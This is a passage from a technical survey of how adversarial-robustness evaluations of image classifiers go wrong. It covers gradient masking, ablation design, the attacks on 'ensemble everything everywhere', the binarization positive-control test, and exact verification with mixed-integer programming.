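*DRIFT* reports that, for its own defence on ImageNet, the gradient had a median length of 1.67 and the two slopes typically differed by 0.001 to 0.01. It presents this as proof that the gradients are informative. The test is weaker than it seems because, unless the reported differences are relative to the slope, they are about as large as the slope itself. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for this network, has 150,528 values, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the slope along it is typically only about 1.67/√150,528, or 0.004.

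Even a perfect match would show only that the gradient is correct at that point. The gradients of Boytsov and colleagues' front end were presumably correct, but following them did not help PGD find adversarial examples.

### When no indicator fires

If no indicator is triggered, the attack had gradients to follow, the loss was fairly smooth near the images tested, the code returned the best result it found, and the search had converged by the time it stopped. The attack's failure is then stronger evidence of robustness than it was before these checks. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

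*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a defence can mask its gradients without any of the five warning signs from Athalye and colleagues, which include the orderings above. Many papers had treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence didn't mask its gradients. The example is parametric noise injection, which adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, it appeared to raise accuracy under ten-step PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, which is lower than without the noise.

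The checks missed this because all the attacks they compared were weak against the noise. PGD beat FGSM, as expected, but neither averaged over the random draws. Ranking attacks can only show that one is weaker than another in the comparison. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding EOT to the checklist for randomised defences, and warn that some masking may still go undetected.

Other attack failures may not match any known symptom. Talluri describes a fault called imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss has a much larger gradient than the other and misdirects the search. This can happen even when everything is deterministic and differentiable. An attack that handles the two terms separately did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

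## Removing parts of the defence to see what each contributes

Evaluators can also change the defence to find out why an attack fails. Most defences have several parts, and the papers that propose them usually claim that each part helps. An ablation study tests this claim by removing or switching off one part and measuring the difference. In robustness research, "ablation" covers three experiments that support different conclusions.

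### Three experiments called ablation

A *defence ablation* removes a component and attacks what is left. If robust accuracy falls, the designer credits the component with the difference.

A *bypass test* checks whether a component hides gradients. The evaluator leaves the component out only while computing the attack, then submits the resulting images to the full defence. Boytsov and colleagues ran one by making adversarial examples without the denoising front ends and using them against the complete ensemble.

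An *attack ablation* keeps the defence as it is and removes parts of the attack, such as random restarts, to see which ones matter.

If removing a component lowers robust accuracy from 60% to 20%, the component may have eliminated adversarial examples or only stopped the attack from finding them. A defence ablation can't distinguish these explanations, but a bypass test often can. If examples made without the component also reduce the full defence's accuracy to about 20%, they existed all along and the component added little or no robustness. If they fail against the full defence, the result is inconclusive, because the two models may differ too much for the examples to transfer.

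Leaving out parts of the defence can also simplify an attack. Tramèr and colleagues compared the four scoring terms of the generative classifier described earlier and found that only one varied much between classes. They ran PGD on that term alone, with more random samples than the defence uses, and accuracy fell below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Attacking stripped-down models

The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking simpler versions of a defence, on which the attack ought to succeed:

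1. Attack the base model with no defence at all.
2. Attack a model that keeps only the parts not meant to provide security. Designers often add such parts to undo a side effect of the defence.
3. If the defence has a non-differentiable component, put that component into an otherwise undefended model and attack the result.
4. Fix any random choices and then gradually restore them, as described earlier.
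5. If a constant controls the strength of the defence, set it to a weak value and attack again.

An attack that fails against the undefended base model has a bug or very weak settings, since PGD reduces ordinary image classifiers to about 0% accuracy at the usual budgets. If a model looks robust with only its non-security parts, the attack is broken, and those parts are probably interfering with it. The evaluator should fix the attack before testing the full defence again.

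If a defence fails when its randomness is fixed, the result is harder to interpret, because an adversarially trained network with added noise should keep some of its robustness even with fixed noise.

Changing a constant to weaken a component can reveal faults in the attack that removing the component would hide. If the earlier staircase defence had a thousand steps per unit instead of ten, it would change the input by less than 0.001, which nobody would expect to provide any protection. PGD still wouldn't move from its starting point, so the attack would clearly be at fault. Removing the staircase completely would have let PGD work without revealing this fault.

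An attack should at least succeed against an undefended model. Success there shows that the code runs and the settings are reasonable, but the attack may still get stuck on the full defence.

The undefended model can also be used to generate transfer attacks. If a defence adds layers to a baseline network, Carlini and colleagues suggest making high-confidence adversarial examples on the baseline and trying them on the defence, which amounts to a bypass test. They also ask authors who combine several techniques to explain why the combination is useful. Some papers omit this work. The paper on Sabre, for example, contained no ablation study.

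### Designing a defence ablation

#### Switching off or retraining

A designer can switch a component off in a finished model or train a new model without it. Switching it off measures what the component does when the model is running, while retraining measures the full effect of leaving it out, including any effect on the network's weights.

The two can give different answers, as they did for ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. ME-Net deletes pixels at random, estimates the missing values and classifies the reconstructed image. Its designers train the classifier on images processed the same way. The best attack reduced the version without adversarial training to 15% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues then switched off the processing and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%.

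Most of the remaining robustness therefore seems to come from the weights. If they had compared ME-Net only with an ordinary network, which would score about 0%, the processing step would have seemed to provide all 15 points at run time. This is also an exception to the rule that a stripped-down model should be easy to break, because training had already changed the model. (Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would break the classifier too.)

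When a component is switched off, the network may make mistakes even without an attack, because it may never have seen unprocessed images in training. The designer should report clean accuracy for every variant, so that readers don't mistake this effect for a loss of robustness.

#### One part at a time or every combination

Removing one component at a time can miss the contribution of components that do the same job. If two filters block the same perturbations, removing either one doesn't reduce robustness, so both look useless. Removing both would show that the defence needs one of them. Adding one component at a time to the base model can miss components that work only together, because neither improves robustness alone.

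Testing every combination avoids both problems, but n components give 2ⁿ variants, or 16 for four components and 1,024 for ten. Removing each component from the full defence, and separately adding each one to the base model, requires fewer tests. If a component's two measured effects differ, it interacts with the others, and the designer can test more combinations that include it.

#### Adapting the attack to each variant

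The same attack is stronger against some variants than others. If one component masks gradients, a fixed attack will do badly whenever that component is present, so the component will seem to provide robustness.

The numbers in this example are invented. A defence combines noise training, which makes the network slightly more robust, with a rounding step, which only masks gradients. The designer builds all four versions, with and without each part, and each has 90% clean accuracy. The table gives each version's robust accuracy under plain PGD and under an attack adapted to that version, which uses BPDA if the version includes rounding.

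| Variant | Plain PGD | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0% | 0% |
| Noise training only | 25% | 25% |
| Rounding only | 70% | 0% |
| Both components | 74% | 25% |

Under plain PGD, removing the rounding step lowers accuracy from 74% to 25%, while removing the noise training lowers it only to 70%. The designer would conclude that rounding contributes 49 points and noise training 4, and might even drop the noise training to save time. Under the adapted attack, however, noise training contributes 25 points and rounding contributes none.

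A bypass test would have exposed the error even without BPDA. The designer already has adversarial examples for the noise-trained network without rounding, and could test the full defence on them. If the full defence's accuracy fell to about 27%, most of the 49 points would disappear. A designer who has attacked every variant can run this test with almost no extra work, by trying each variant's adversarial examples on all the others.

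### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) set out to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Their defence, whose spiky loss surface was described earlier, had been through several ablations before outsiders attacked it.

The defence gives the network four copies of each image at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds random noise, shifts and small changes in contrast and colour to the copies. It also takes predictions from many layers of the network, not only the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer label a dog as a car, predictions from most earlier layers are still "dog".

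A rule they named CrossMax combines the layers' predictions, and its purpose is to stop one badly fooled layer from outvoting the rest. Suppose three layers give these scores to a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

A plain mean gives 3.0 for cat, 8.7 for dog and 0.3 for frog, so layer 3 is enough to make the answer "dog". CrossMax works in three steps:

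1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The rows become (0, −2, −4), (0, −1, −5) and (−20, 0, −19).
2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from all of that class's scores. Only the frog column changes, to 0, −1 and −15.
3. For each class, take the score at a fixed rank. The second-highest scores are 0 for cat, −1 for dog and −1 for frog, so the answer is "cat".

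#### The evidence for the defence

On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the strongest version of the defence without adversarial training had 71.88% accuracy under AutoAttack's setting for randomised models, compared with 73.71% for the best model on RobustBench. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the defence scored 48.16%, compared with a previous best of 42.67%. A little adversarial training raised the defence's scores to 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100.

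Fort and Lakshminarayanan also estimated what each part contributed on CIFAR-10. They credited the multiple resolutions with about 40 points and the layer predictions with about 10 more. Combining three such models with CrossMax added a further 20.

Their own results show how much these credits depend on the order. Combining three saved copies of the multi-resolution network, without the layer predictions, already gave 67.97%. Adding the layer predictions to a single network had raised accuracy by about 12 points, from 41.44% to 53.12%, but the version with both was only about 4 points above 67.97%. (The comparison is rough, because the saved copies came from one training run and the final version combined three runs. Each figure also rests on 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 points.)

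Other evidence seemed to rule out gradient masking. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a uniform grey picture and followed the gradient towards "apple" for 400 steps, they got a recognisable apple, whereas ordinary networks produce noise. Zhang and colleagues, who later attacked the defence, called this perhaps the most convincing evidence for it, because earlier robust models had behaved the same way and the attack was clearly making progress. However, they point out that a model can have gradients like these without being robust, as the earlier ME-Net did.

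Fort and Lakshminarayanan also ran an ablation on CrossMax itself. For ten separately trained networks at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with neither of the two subtractions, 4% with only the first and 0% with only the second. It was 22% with both in the right order and 0% with the order reversed. Someone who tested each subtraction only on its own would have rejected both, so in this case it was right to test every combination.

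They did a similar experiment on a CIFAR-100 model that used layer predictions and light adversarial training. Accuracy was 57.81% with the full CrossMax rule, 39.06% with a mean in place of the final ranking step, and 40.62% with a plain mean and no subtractions. They argued that if the rule had been accidentally masking gradients, removing the ranking step would have caused a critical loss of robustness. It didn't, so they concluded that the rule was very likely not masking gradients.

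The experiment can't support that conclusion. A fall of almost 19 points could mean that the ranking step gives real protection or that it makes adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. The 39% that remains isn't evidence against such masking, because the random transformations were still present and could have interfered with every attack. The experiment lacked a bypass test, in which adversarial images made on the version with a plain mean are submitted to the full defence.

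#### Removing the randomness and CrossMax

The loss plots described earlier had shown Zhang and colleagues that randomness was only part of the problem, since disabling it still left a broad dip. (The original evaluation had also scored just 60% on a planted-vulnerability test, which the next section explains.)

They then replaced CrossMax with a plain mean and could reliably lower accuracy. They reasoned that either CrossMax provided all the robustness or it was masking gradients. To find out which, they tested the real defence on the adversarial examples they had made against the version with a mean. Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 34.6% to 22.2% on CIFAR-100, so CrossMax had been keeping PGD from finding many adversarial examples.

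The way CrossMax works may explain this. In the example with three layers, the final score for "dog" comes from layer 2, so the gradient gives almost no information about how to change the other layers' scores for that class. When the attack changes the ranking, the final score comes from another layer and the gradient changes too. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented this switching as an advantage because it gives the attacker a moving target.

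Jordan's *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble* tested CrossMax separately on an ensemble of networks and found an even clearer result. Adversarial examples made on a standard ensemble and transferred to the CrossMax version reduced its robust accuracy from about 77% to about 2%.

#### The ladder of attacks

Zhang and colleagues report their attack on the full defence step by step, with each row after plain PGD keeping the earlier improvements and adding another. The figures are from the corrected version of February 2025 and are averaged over ten runs on 100 images.

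| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + examples made with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more tuning of steps, random draws and loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

A second attack, built on Auto-PGD, reached 13.8% and 15.9%. Using whichever attack worked better brought accuracy down to 10.9% and 13.6%.

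The first version, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024), added two stages after EOT. A few steps of PGD on the real defence gave 19.8% and 12.5%, and several restarts of that stage then gave 3.5% and 0.3%. The restarts contained the bug mentioned earlier, which let perturbations exceed the budget. The corrected version drops both stages and claims only that the defence is much less robust than its designers reported.

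In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes trying to reproduce the attack with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, getting inconsistent results and then finding the bug in the original code. The largest pixel change was 8/255 after one round, as intended, but about 15.8/255 after two, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. With the default of 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, more than enough to turn any image into a grey rectangle, so the 0.3% was very weak evidence of robustness or its absence at 8/255.

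Fort also ran an adaptive attack within the correct budget and measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This preliminary figure is for a stronger model than the public one Zhang and colleagues attacked, so it doesn't contradict their 13.8%. Both figures are upper bounds and are far below the original 48%.

Fort also objects that some of the successful attacks may have changed what the image shows. When a lecture audience saw two attacked images and a short list of classes, most people chose the same classes as the model, labelling a house as a road and a patch of sea as a mountain. An attack that changes the correct answer should not count as a success. But two images and a restricted choice are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations looked like the new class.

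Neither side has used the stronger attack to repeat the original component-by-component comparison, so it is unclear which parts of the defence provide the remaining 11–14%.

### Why a ladder doesn't measure each step

The difference between two rows of the ladder measures the effect of adding a step to all the earlier ones, so the 5.1 points for EOT on CIFAR-10 don't measure its effect on its own. Zhang and colleagues think that 500 steps of PGD already helped to deal with the randomness, which would reduce the effect of adding EOT.

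The last row also combines several changes, including up to 100 random draws for EOT, so EOT also accounts for some of its 16-point fall on CIFAR-10. In a separate experiment on 32 images, Zhang and colleagues varied only the number of draws. They found that the attack needed many draws, but that using more than 100 gave no consistent gain.

The drop in accuracy attributed to each part of an attack can depend heavily on the order in which the parts are added. In an invented example, a defence has 54% accuracy under PGD. Adding a bypass of one component reduces this to 33%, adding EOT instead reduces it to 30%, and adding both reduces it to 27%. The final attack is the same in either order, but if the bypass is added first, it accounts for 21 points and EOT for 6. If EOT is added first, it accounts for 24 points and the bypass for 3.

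The evaluator can measure a step's contribution both by removing it from the final attack and by adding it alone to the basic one. In the example, removing EOT weakens the final attack by 6 points, while adding it to plain PGD strengthens that attack by 24. Reporting both numbers shows that the effects of EOT and the bypass overlap.

If each step needs a single number, the evaluator can average its effect over every order of the steps. This average is called the Shapley value. It gives 12 points to the bypass and 15 to EOT, which add up to the full 27-point fall. With four steps, there are 24 orders but only 16 different attacks to run.

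An evaluator who wants only the lowest accuracy doesn't need any of this. A ladder is a good record of how an attack developed and lets readers see that each addition helped at the time.

### Whether combined defences are stronger

Designers often hope that combining several weak defences will make a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three combinations. For each, it measured the average ℓ2 distance that an adaptive attack needed and compared it with the distance for an undefended network.

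| Combination | Data | No defence | Colour reduction alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Ensemble of specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not applicable | 2.50 |
| Three separate detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not applicable | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing makes two copies of an image, one with fewer colours and one with smoothed pixels, and rejects the image if the classifier's outputs for the original and the copies differ too much. Its designers expected the two methods to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. The attack beat the combination on every image. On MNIST, the distance it needed between the original and altered images was only 23% greater than for colour reduction alone.

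On CIFAR-10 the combination seemed weaker than colour reduction alone, which is suspicious. An image that passes the combined check must give similar outputs with and without colour reduction, so most images that fool the combination should also fool colour reduction alone. The figure of 0.945 for colour reduction alone was therefore probably too high. He and colleagues had attacked colour reduction by optimising on a model without it and checking whether any image along the way also fooled the model with it. But their attack on the combination also used gradients from the smoothed copy.

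The specialists were classifiers trained on different groups of classes alongside one general classifier. For every image, the attack made all the relevant classifiers give the same wrong label.

The three detectors came from separate papers, and the combination rejected an image if any of them did. Combining them added little because adversarial examples made for one detector often fooled the others. Examples made to fool Metzen and colleagues' detector also fooled the other two 51% and 92% of the time.

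#### Additions to adversarial training

Adding a component to adversarial training can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found this in three of the thirteen defences they evaluated. A fourth, Mixup Inference, made almost no difference to robustness. All the figures below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Defence with adversarial training | Original evaluation | Stronger attack | Adversarial training alone |
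|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% | 0.16% | over 40% |
| ME-Net | 50% | 32% | over 40% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | higher than 37% |
| Mixup Inference | about 57% | 43.9% | 42.5% |

Adversarial training works only if the attack used in training finds good adversarial examples. A component that masks gradients weakens that attack too, so the network trains on poor examples and doesn't learn to resist better ones. This probably happened with ME-Net, which was trained with BPDA but without averaging gradients over the random choice of deleted pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 choices, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Switching the component off after training would not undo its effect on the weights, so a fair comparison needs a network trained without it.

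Asymmetrical adversarial training had a different problem. It uses one detector for each class and chooses the class with the highest score. Training lowers the scores of the wrong detectors on perturbed images, but it raises the score of the correct detector only on clean ones. An attacker can therefore aim to lower the correct score as well as raise a wrong one. The original attack tried only to raise a wrong score, which doesn't change the label if the correct score rises by as much. Tramèr and colleagues suggest training all the detectors on perturbed images. (The 55% and 37% are for thresholds that reject 5% of clean images.)

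Mixup Inference blends the input with other images, runs the network on each blend and averages the results. Its designers' adaptive attack made several perturbations separately and then averaged them. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending step, which shrank the apparent benefit over the base model from more than 14 points to 1.4. They thought a longer attack would probably reduce accuracy further.

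Some combinations may still help. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, agree that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They studied ensembles in which each network learns a different yes-or-no division of the classes, so that the pattern of answers identifies the class even if some answers are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of an earlier defence of this type, the one with the unstable log(exp(v)) operation, from a reported 57% to below 5%. Philippon and Gagné changed the architecture and made the networks more diverse, and found that the new ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ones.

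## Trying the attack on a model known to be vulnerable

When an attack fails against a defence such as Philippon and Gagné's ensembles, the defence may be robust or the attack may be weak. One way to find out is to run the same attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. If the attack doesn't find them, its failure against the real defence is no evidence of robustness.

Laboratories call this a positive control. A technician runs a virus test on a sample known to contain the virus before trusting a patient's negative result. If the sample also tests negative, the test is faulty and the patient's result is not evidence that they are free of the virus.

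An undefended network is a weak control because it lacks the components that might be disrupting the attack. A better control keeps those components and adds a vulnerability.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues built such a control in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) and compared it to a software unit test. It uses the ε-ball, the set of all images within the perturbation budget of a test image. For the ℓ∞ distance, this set is a cube with very many corners. The steps below use the paper's usual settings.

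1. Take a test image and remove the network's last layer, which turns internal measurements called features into class scores. Keep everything before it, including any component that might mask gradients.
2. Sample 999 random points inside the ε-ball, stopping 5% short of its edge. The original image makes 1,000 inner points.
3. Sample one point from a corner of the ball, where every pixel value has moved up or down by exactly ε. This is the planted adversarial example.
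4. Compute the features of all 1,001 points and train a new last layer, or readout, that labels the inner points 0 and the corner point 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
5. Rescale the readout so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's, since unusually large or small logits can defeat a weak attack.
6. Run the original attack on this two-class model, with the same settings and budget as in the real evaluation. It succeeds if it finds any allowed image with label 1.
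7. Let random search try to do the same, with about as many tries as the attack has queries.

If f* is the part of the network that stays and g is the new readout, the model under attack is h(x) = g(f*(x)). The original image x and the planted image x′ satisfy

h(x) = 0, h(x′) = 1 and ‖x′ − x‖∞ = ε

The evaluator repeats this with a new readout for each image. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and ran random search with 400 points per image, half of them from corners.

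Each two-class model labels its original image correctly but has an adversarial example within the budget, so the true robust accuracy across the test is 0%. An attack that scores 0.3 would measure it as 70%.

The staircase defence from earlier sections rounds its input up to the next tenth. Suppose the input is 0.42, the budget is 0.1, the inner points lie between 0.34 and 0.50, and the planted point is 0.52. The staircase turns the inner points into 0.4 or 0.5 and the planted point into 0.6, so a readout with a threshold of 0.55 separates them. PGD starting at 0.42 still fails because it has no slope to follow. Random search succeeds on any point above 0.50, which is 10% of the allowed range, so 20 tries would find at least one such point 88% of the time. PGD with BPDA reaches 0.52 and succeeds.

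#### Setting the difficulty

Almost any attack can pass a test that is too easy. If the test is too hard, a good attack may fail because the planted adversarial example is harder to find than those in the real defence. The success rate of random search helps show how easy the test is.

Adding inner points makes the test harder, because the readout has to give the ordinary label to more of the ball, while adding planted points makes it easier. The evaluator can also move the readout's decision boundary closer to the planted point, so that fewer images count as adversarial. Zimmermann and colleagues placed it almost at the planted point.

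They showed the effect on a defence by Mustafa and colleagues. The original PGD attack left this defence with 32.32% robust accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16%, and FAB, another part of AutoAttack, left 0.71%. As they made the test harder by moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point, random search, PGD and Auto-PGD all found the point less often, while FAB still found it every time.

They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and relaxing it until the attack succeeds nearly every time. If the attack doesn't reach that rate on any version, it fails. Otherwise, the evaluator compares its score with that of random search, and a small gap means that passing is little evidence that the attack is effective. A defence's designer can make the test easier until a favoured attack passes, so the score is informative only alongside the result for random search.

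#### The pass mark

The pass mark was 0.95, so an attack could miss up to 25 of 512 images and still pass. A perfect attack would score 1.0, because every image has an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues don't derive the 0.95 figure, and it is best read as a convention for "nearly perfect". The exact value matters little for very low scores, or for the 60% in the original evaluation of "ensemble everything everywhere". It matters more for a score such as 0.93, where the evaluator should look at the missed images before drawing a conclusion.

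### Two tests for defences with detectors

An attack on a defence with a detector has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for these defences and leave the detector unchanged.

In the *regular test*, the evaluator redraws the planted point until the detector accepts it. The attack must then find an image that has label 1 and that the detector accepts. Some attacks, such as the one Tramèr and colleagues used against *The Odds are Odd*, need an ordinary image from another class to imitate. For these, the evaluator adds accepted points from outside the ball, at 1.75 times the budget, and trains the readout to give them label 1 as well.

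An attack that ignores the detector can still pass the regular test, because a detector designed for the original ten-class problem may reject very few images in the new one. The *inverted test* therefore reverses the detector's decision. The planted point is now one that the detector rejects, and the attack must find an image with label 1 that the detector rejects.

Suppose a detector rejects 10% of the images an attack produces. If the attack always fools the classifier but ignores the detector, it would score about 0.9 on the regular test and 0.1 on the inverted one. Its overall score is the lower of the two, because an attack has to pass both tests.

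### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, including thermometer encoding, k-Winners-Take-All and *The Odds are Odd*. Three of the defences used detectors. A better attack lowered each defence's robust accuracy by at least 12%, so all 13 evaluations were flawed. The test flagged 11 of them.

Nobody had yet broken two of the 11 defences, so the test gave new information about them. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed the planted adversarial example on 96% of images. The fault was in batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside a network using averages. These averages should stay fixed after training, but the evaluation code kept updating them, so the model changed during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the averages and increased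 the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new version of PGD that also made the image's features resemble those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

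In both cases, the low score came before anyone knew how to break the defence. Zimmermann and colleagues think a low score should be enough to reject an evaluation, just as a mathematician can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line without disproving the theorem. The defence may still be robust, but the evaluation gives no reason to believe it is.

The test caught 11 of the 13 flawed evaluations, but the sample contained no sound ones, so this result doesn't show how often the test would flag a sound evaluation. The nearest substitutes are the 13 evaluations with improved attacks, nine of which passed.

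#### The two misses

One of the flawed evaluations that passed was of EMPIR, a defence by Sen and colleagues that combines networks of different numerical precision. The attack worked properly, but the evaluation code gave it the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it moved each image away from the model's prediction. If the model mistook a frog for a deer, the attack pushed the image away from "deer" and sometimes changed the model's answer to "frog", which the evaluation counted as a success for the defence.

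The binarization test can't expose this mistake because each two-class model labels its original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels always match. In the real evaluation, it would have been enough to check that no image the model got wrong before the attack counted towards robust accuracy.

The other defence the test missed was Zhang and Wang's variant of adversarial training. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, even after Zimmermann and colleagues raised the number of inner points from 999 to 9,999. They suspect many more inner points might have made the test hard enough. Until someone tries that, I would call the result inconclusive rather than a pass, since the attack had little room to do better than random search.

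#### Attacks that broke the defence but failed the test

Four of the improved attacks broke the defences they targeted but still scored below 0.95. The four defences were Mixup Inference, one by Mustafa and colleagues, one by Zhang and Xu, and a "honeypot" defence that plants vulnerabilities to trap attackers.

An attack can break a weak defence and still score low on the test because the test usually contains a single planted example with the decision boundary almost touching it, whereas a weak defence may have adversarial examples all around an image. The breaks are still valid, but the low scores suggest that a better attack could lower the remaining accuracy further.

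#### Where the test doesn't fit

The test replaces the last layer, so it can't detect masking that happens there unless the new readout works the same way as the original. For a defence that used an ensemble of readouts, Zimmermann and colleagues trained an ensemble of two-class readouts. They expect the test to be difficult or impossible to adapt to some designs, such as generative classifiers.

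Some attacks also can't be run in their usual form on a two-class model. For example, AutoAttack's ratio loss needs at least three logits. The evaluator has to change the loss, so the test no longer covers exactly the attack used in the real evaluation.

It is unclear whether anyone has published an equivalent test for attacks on language models. The binarization test doesn't carry over directly, because prompts have no natural ε-ball to sample from and no boundary on which to place an example.

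### Defences that others have already broken

A simpler control, which also works for language models, is to try a new attack on an old defence that others have broken. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for any new attack algorithm, because it is easy to design one that fails against every model. They also suggest building deliberately insecure models to test it on.

If an earlier attack broke the model, the evaluator can use the accuracy it reached as a target for a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the adversarially trained version of k-Winners-Take-All to 0.16% accuracy. If a new attack leaves that model at 30% on the same images and with the same budget, it has missed adversarial examples for almost 30% of the images.

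The defence known to be vulnerable should resemble the new one. An attack that works despite the jagged loss of k-Winners-Take-All may still fail against a detector, and breaking a defence that only rounds pixels is little evidence that the attack can handle randomness. The binarization test avoids this problem by using the new defence's own components.

### Exact answers on small networks

For small networks, an evaluator can check an attack's results against those of a verifier, a program that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists.

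In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested an attack by Carlini and Wagner that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units on MNIST and chose ten images, with nine wrong target labels for each. The attack's result gave an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. They then ran a binary search with a verifier called Reluplex to narrow the range of possible distances to 0.001.

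Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 ℓ∞ searches on the ordinary network and 81 of 90 on an adversarially trained version. In both groups, the nearest adversarial example was about 12% closer on average than the one the attack had found. In some cases it was 30–40% closer, because the gradient had first led the attack away from it. Random starting steps didn't help much, but a small step towards the true nearest example did.

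The similar gaps on the two networks are evidence against gradient masking. If adversarial training had only made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find, the gap should have grown. In the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average true distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, so the training had made this small network more robust. The distance fell in seven of those searches.

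#### Exact robust accuracy

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made exact checks possible on larger networks. Their verifier handles networks built from ReLUs, units that output y = max(z, 0) for an input z. If the allowed perturbations can only bring z between a negative number l and a positive number u, the unit is equivalent to these constraints:

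y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting a to 1 forces y to equal z, and setting it to 0 forces y to be 0. A solver then looks for values of these switches and of the pixels that give a wrong label. If there are none, the image is provably robust at that budget. The search is manageable because most units can't change state within the budget. In one MNIST network with 4,804 units, only 121 could on average.

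The table compares PGD with the exact answer for four networks of this design, each trained to be robust at the budget shown. The last column is calculated from the published error rates and covers only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Share of vulnerable images that PGD broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 89% |
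| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 57% |

PGD would have fallen short of a pass mark of 0.95 on all four networks. The images it missed hardly affected the measured accuracy at a budget of 0.1, because few images were vulnerable, but they added almost ten points at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to miss an image when its nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget.

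Exact results also provide a negative control. If an attack "succeeds" on an image that a verifier has proved robust, either the proof is wrong or the attack is invalid, for example because it exceeds the budget. A positive control can't reveal this kind of error, because the error only makes the attack more successful.

The main limitation is network size. Tjeng and colleagues analysed a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at 8/255, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. But the network's training had made proofs easier, and its robust accuracy was below 23%. An attack that works well on a small network may fail against a large defence with different components.

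#### Checking the verifiers

Verifiers can also be wrong. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with planted backdoors that depend on how a computer rounds numbers or orders its additions. The verifier by Tjeng and colleagues gave unsound results on four of the five kinds of backdoor tested. These failures are a reason to check surprising proofs, but exact results are still worth keeping because ordinary networks aren't built to exploit rounding.

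In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers with planted adversarial examples. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify particular points and resist attacks everywhere else. Three well-known verifiers wrongly certified some of these networks as robust. Two of the three used the same software library, which mishandled one kind of averaging layer until its developers fixed it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark, in which any claimed proof of robustness probably indicates a bug.

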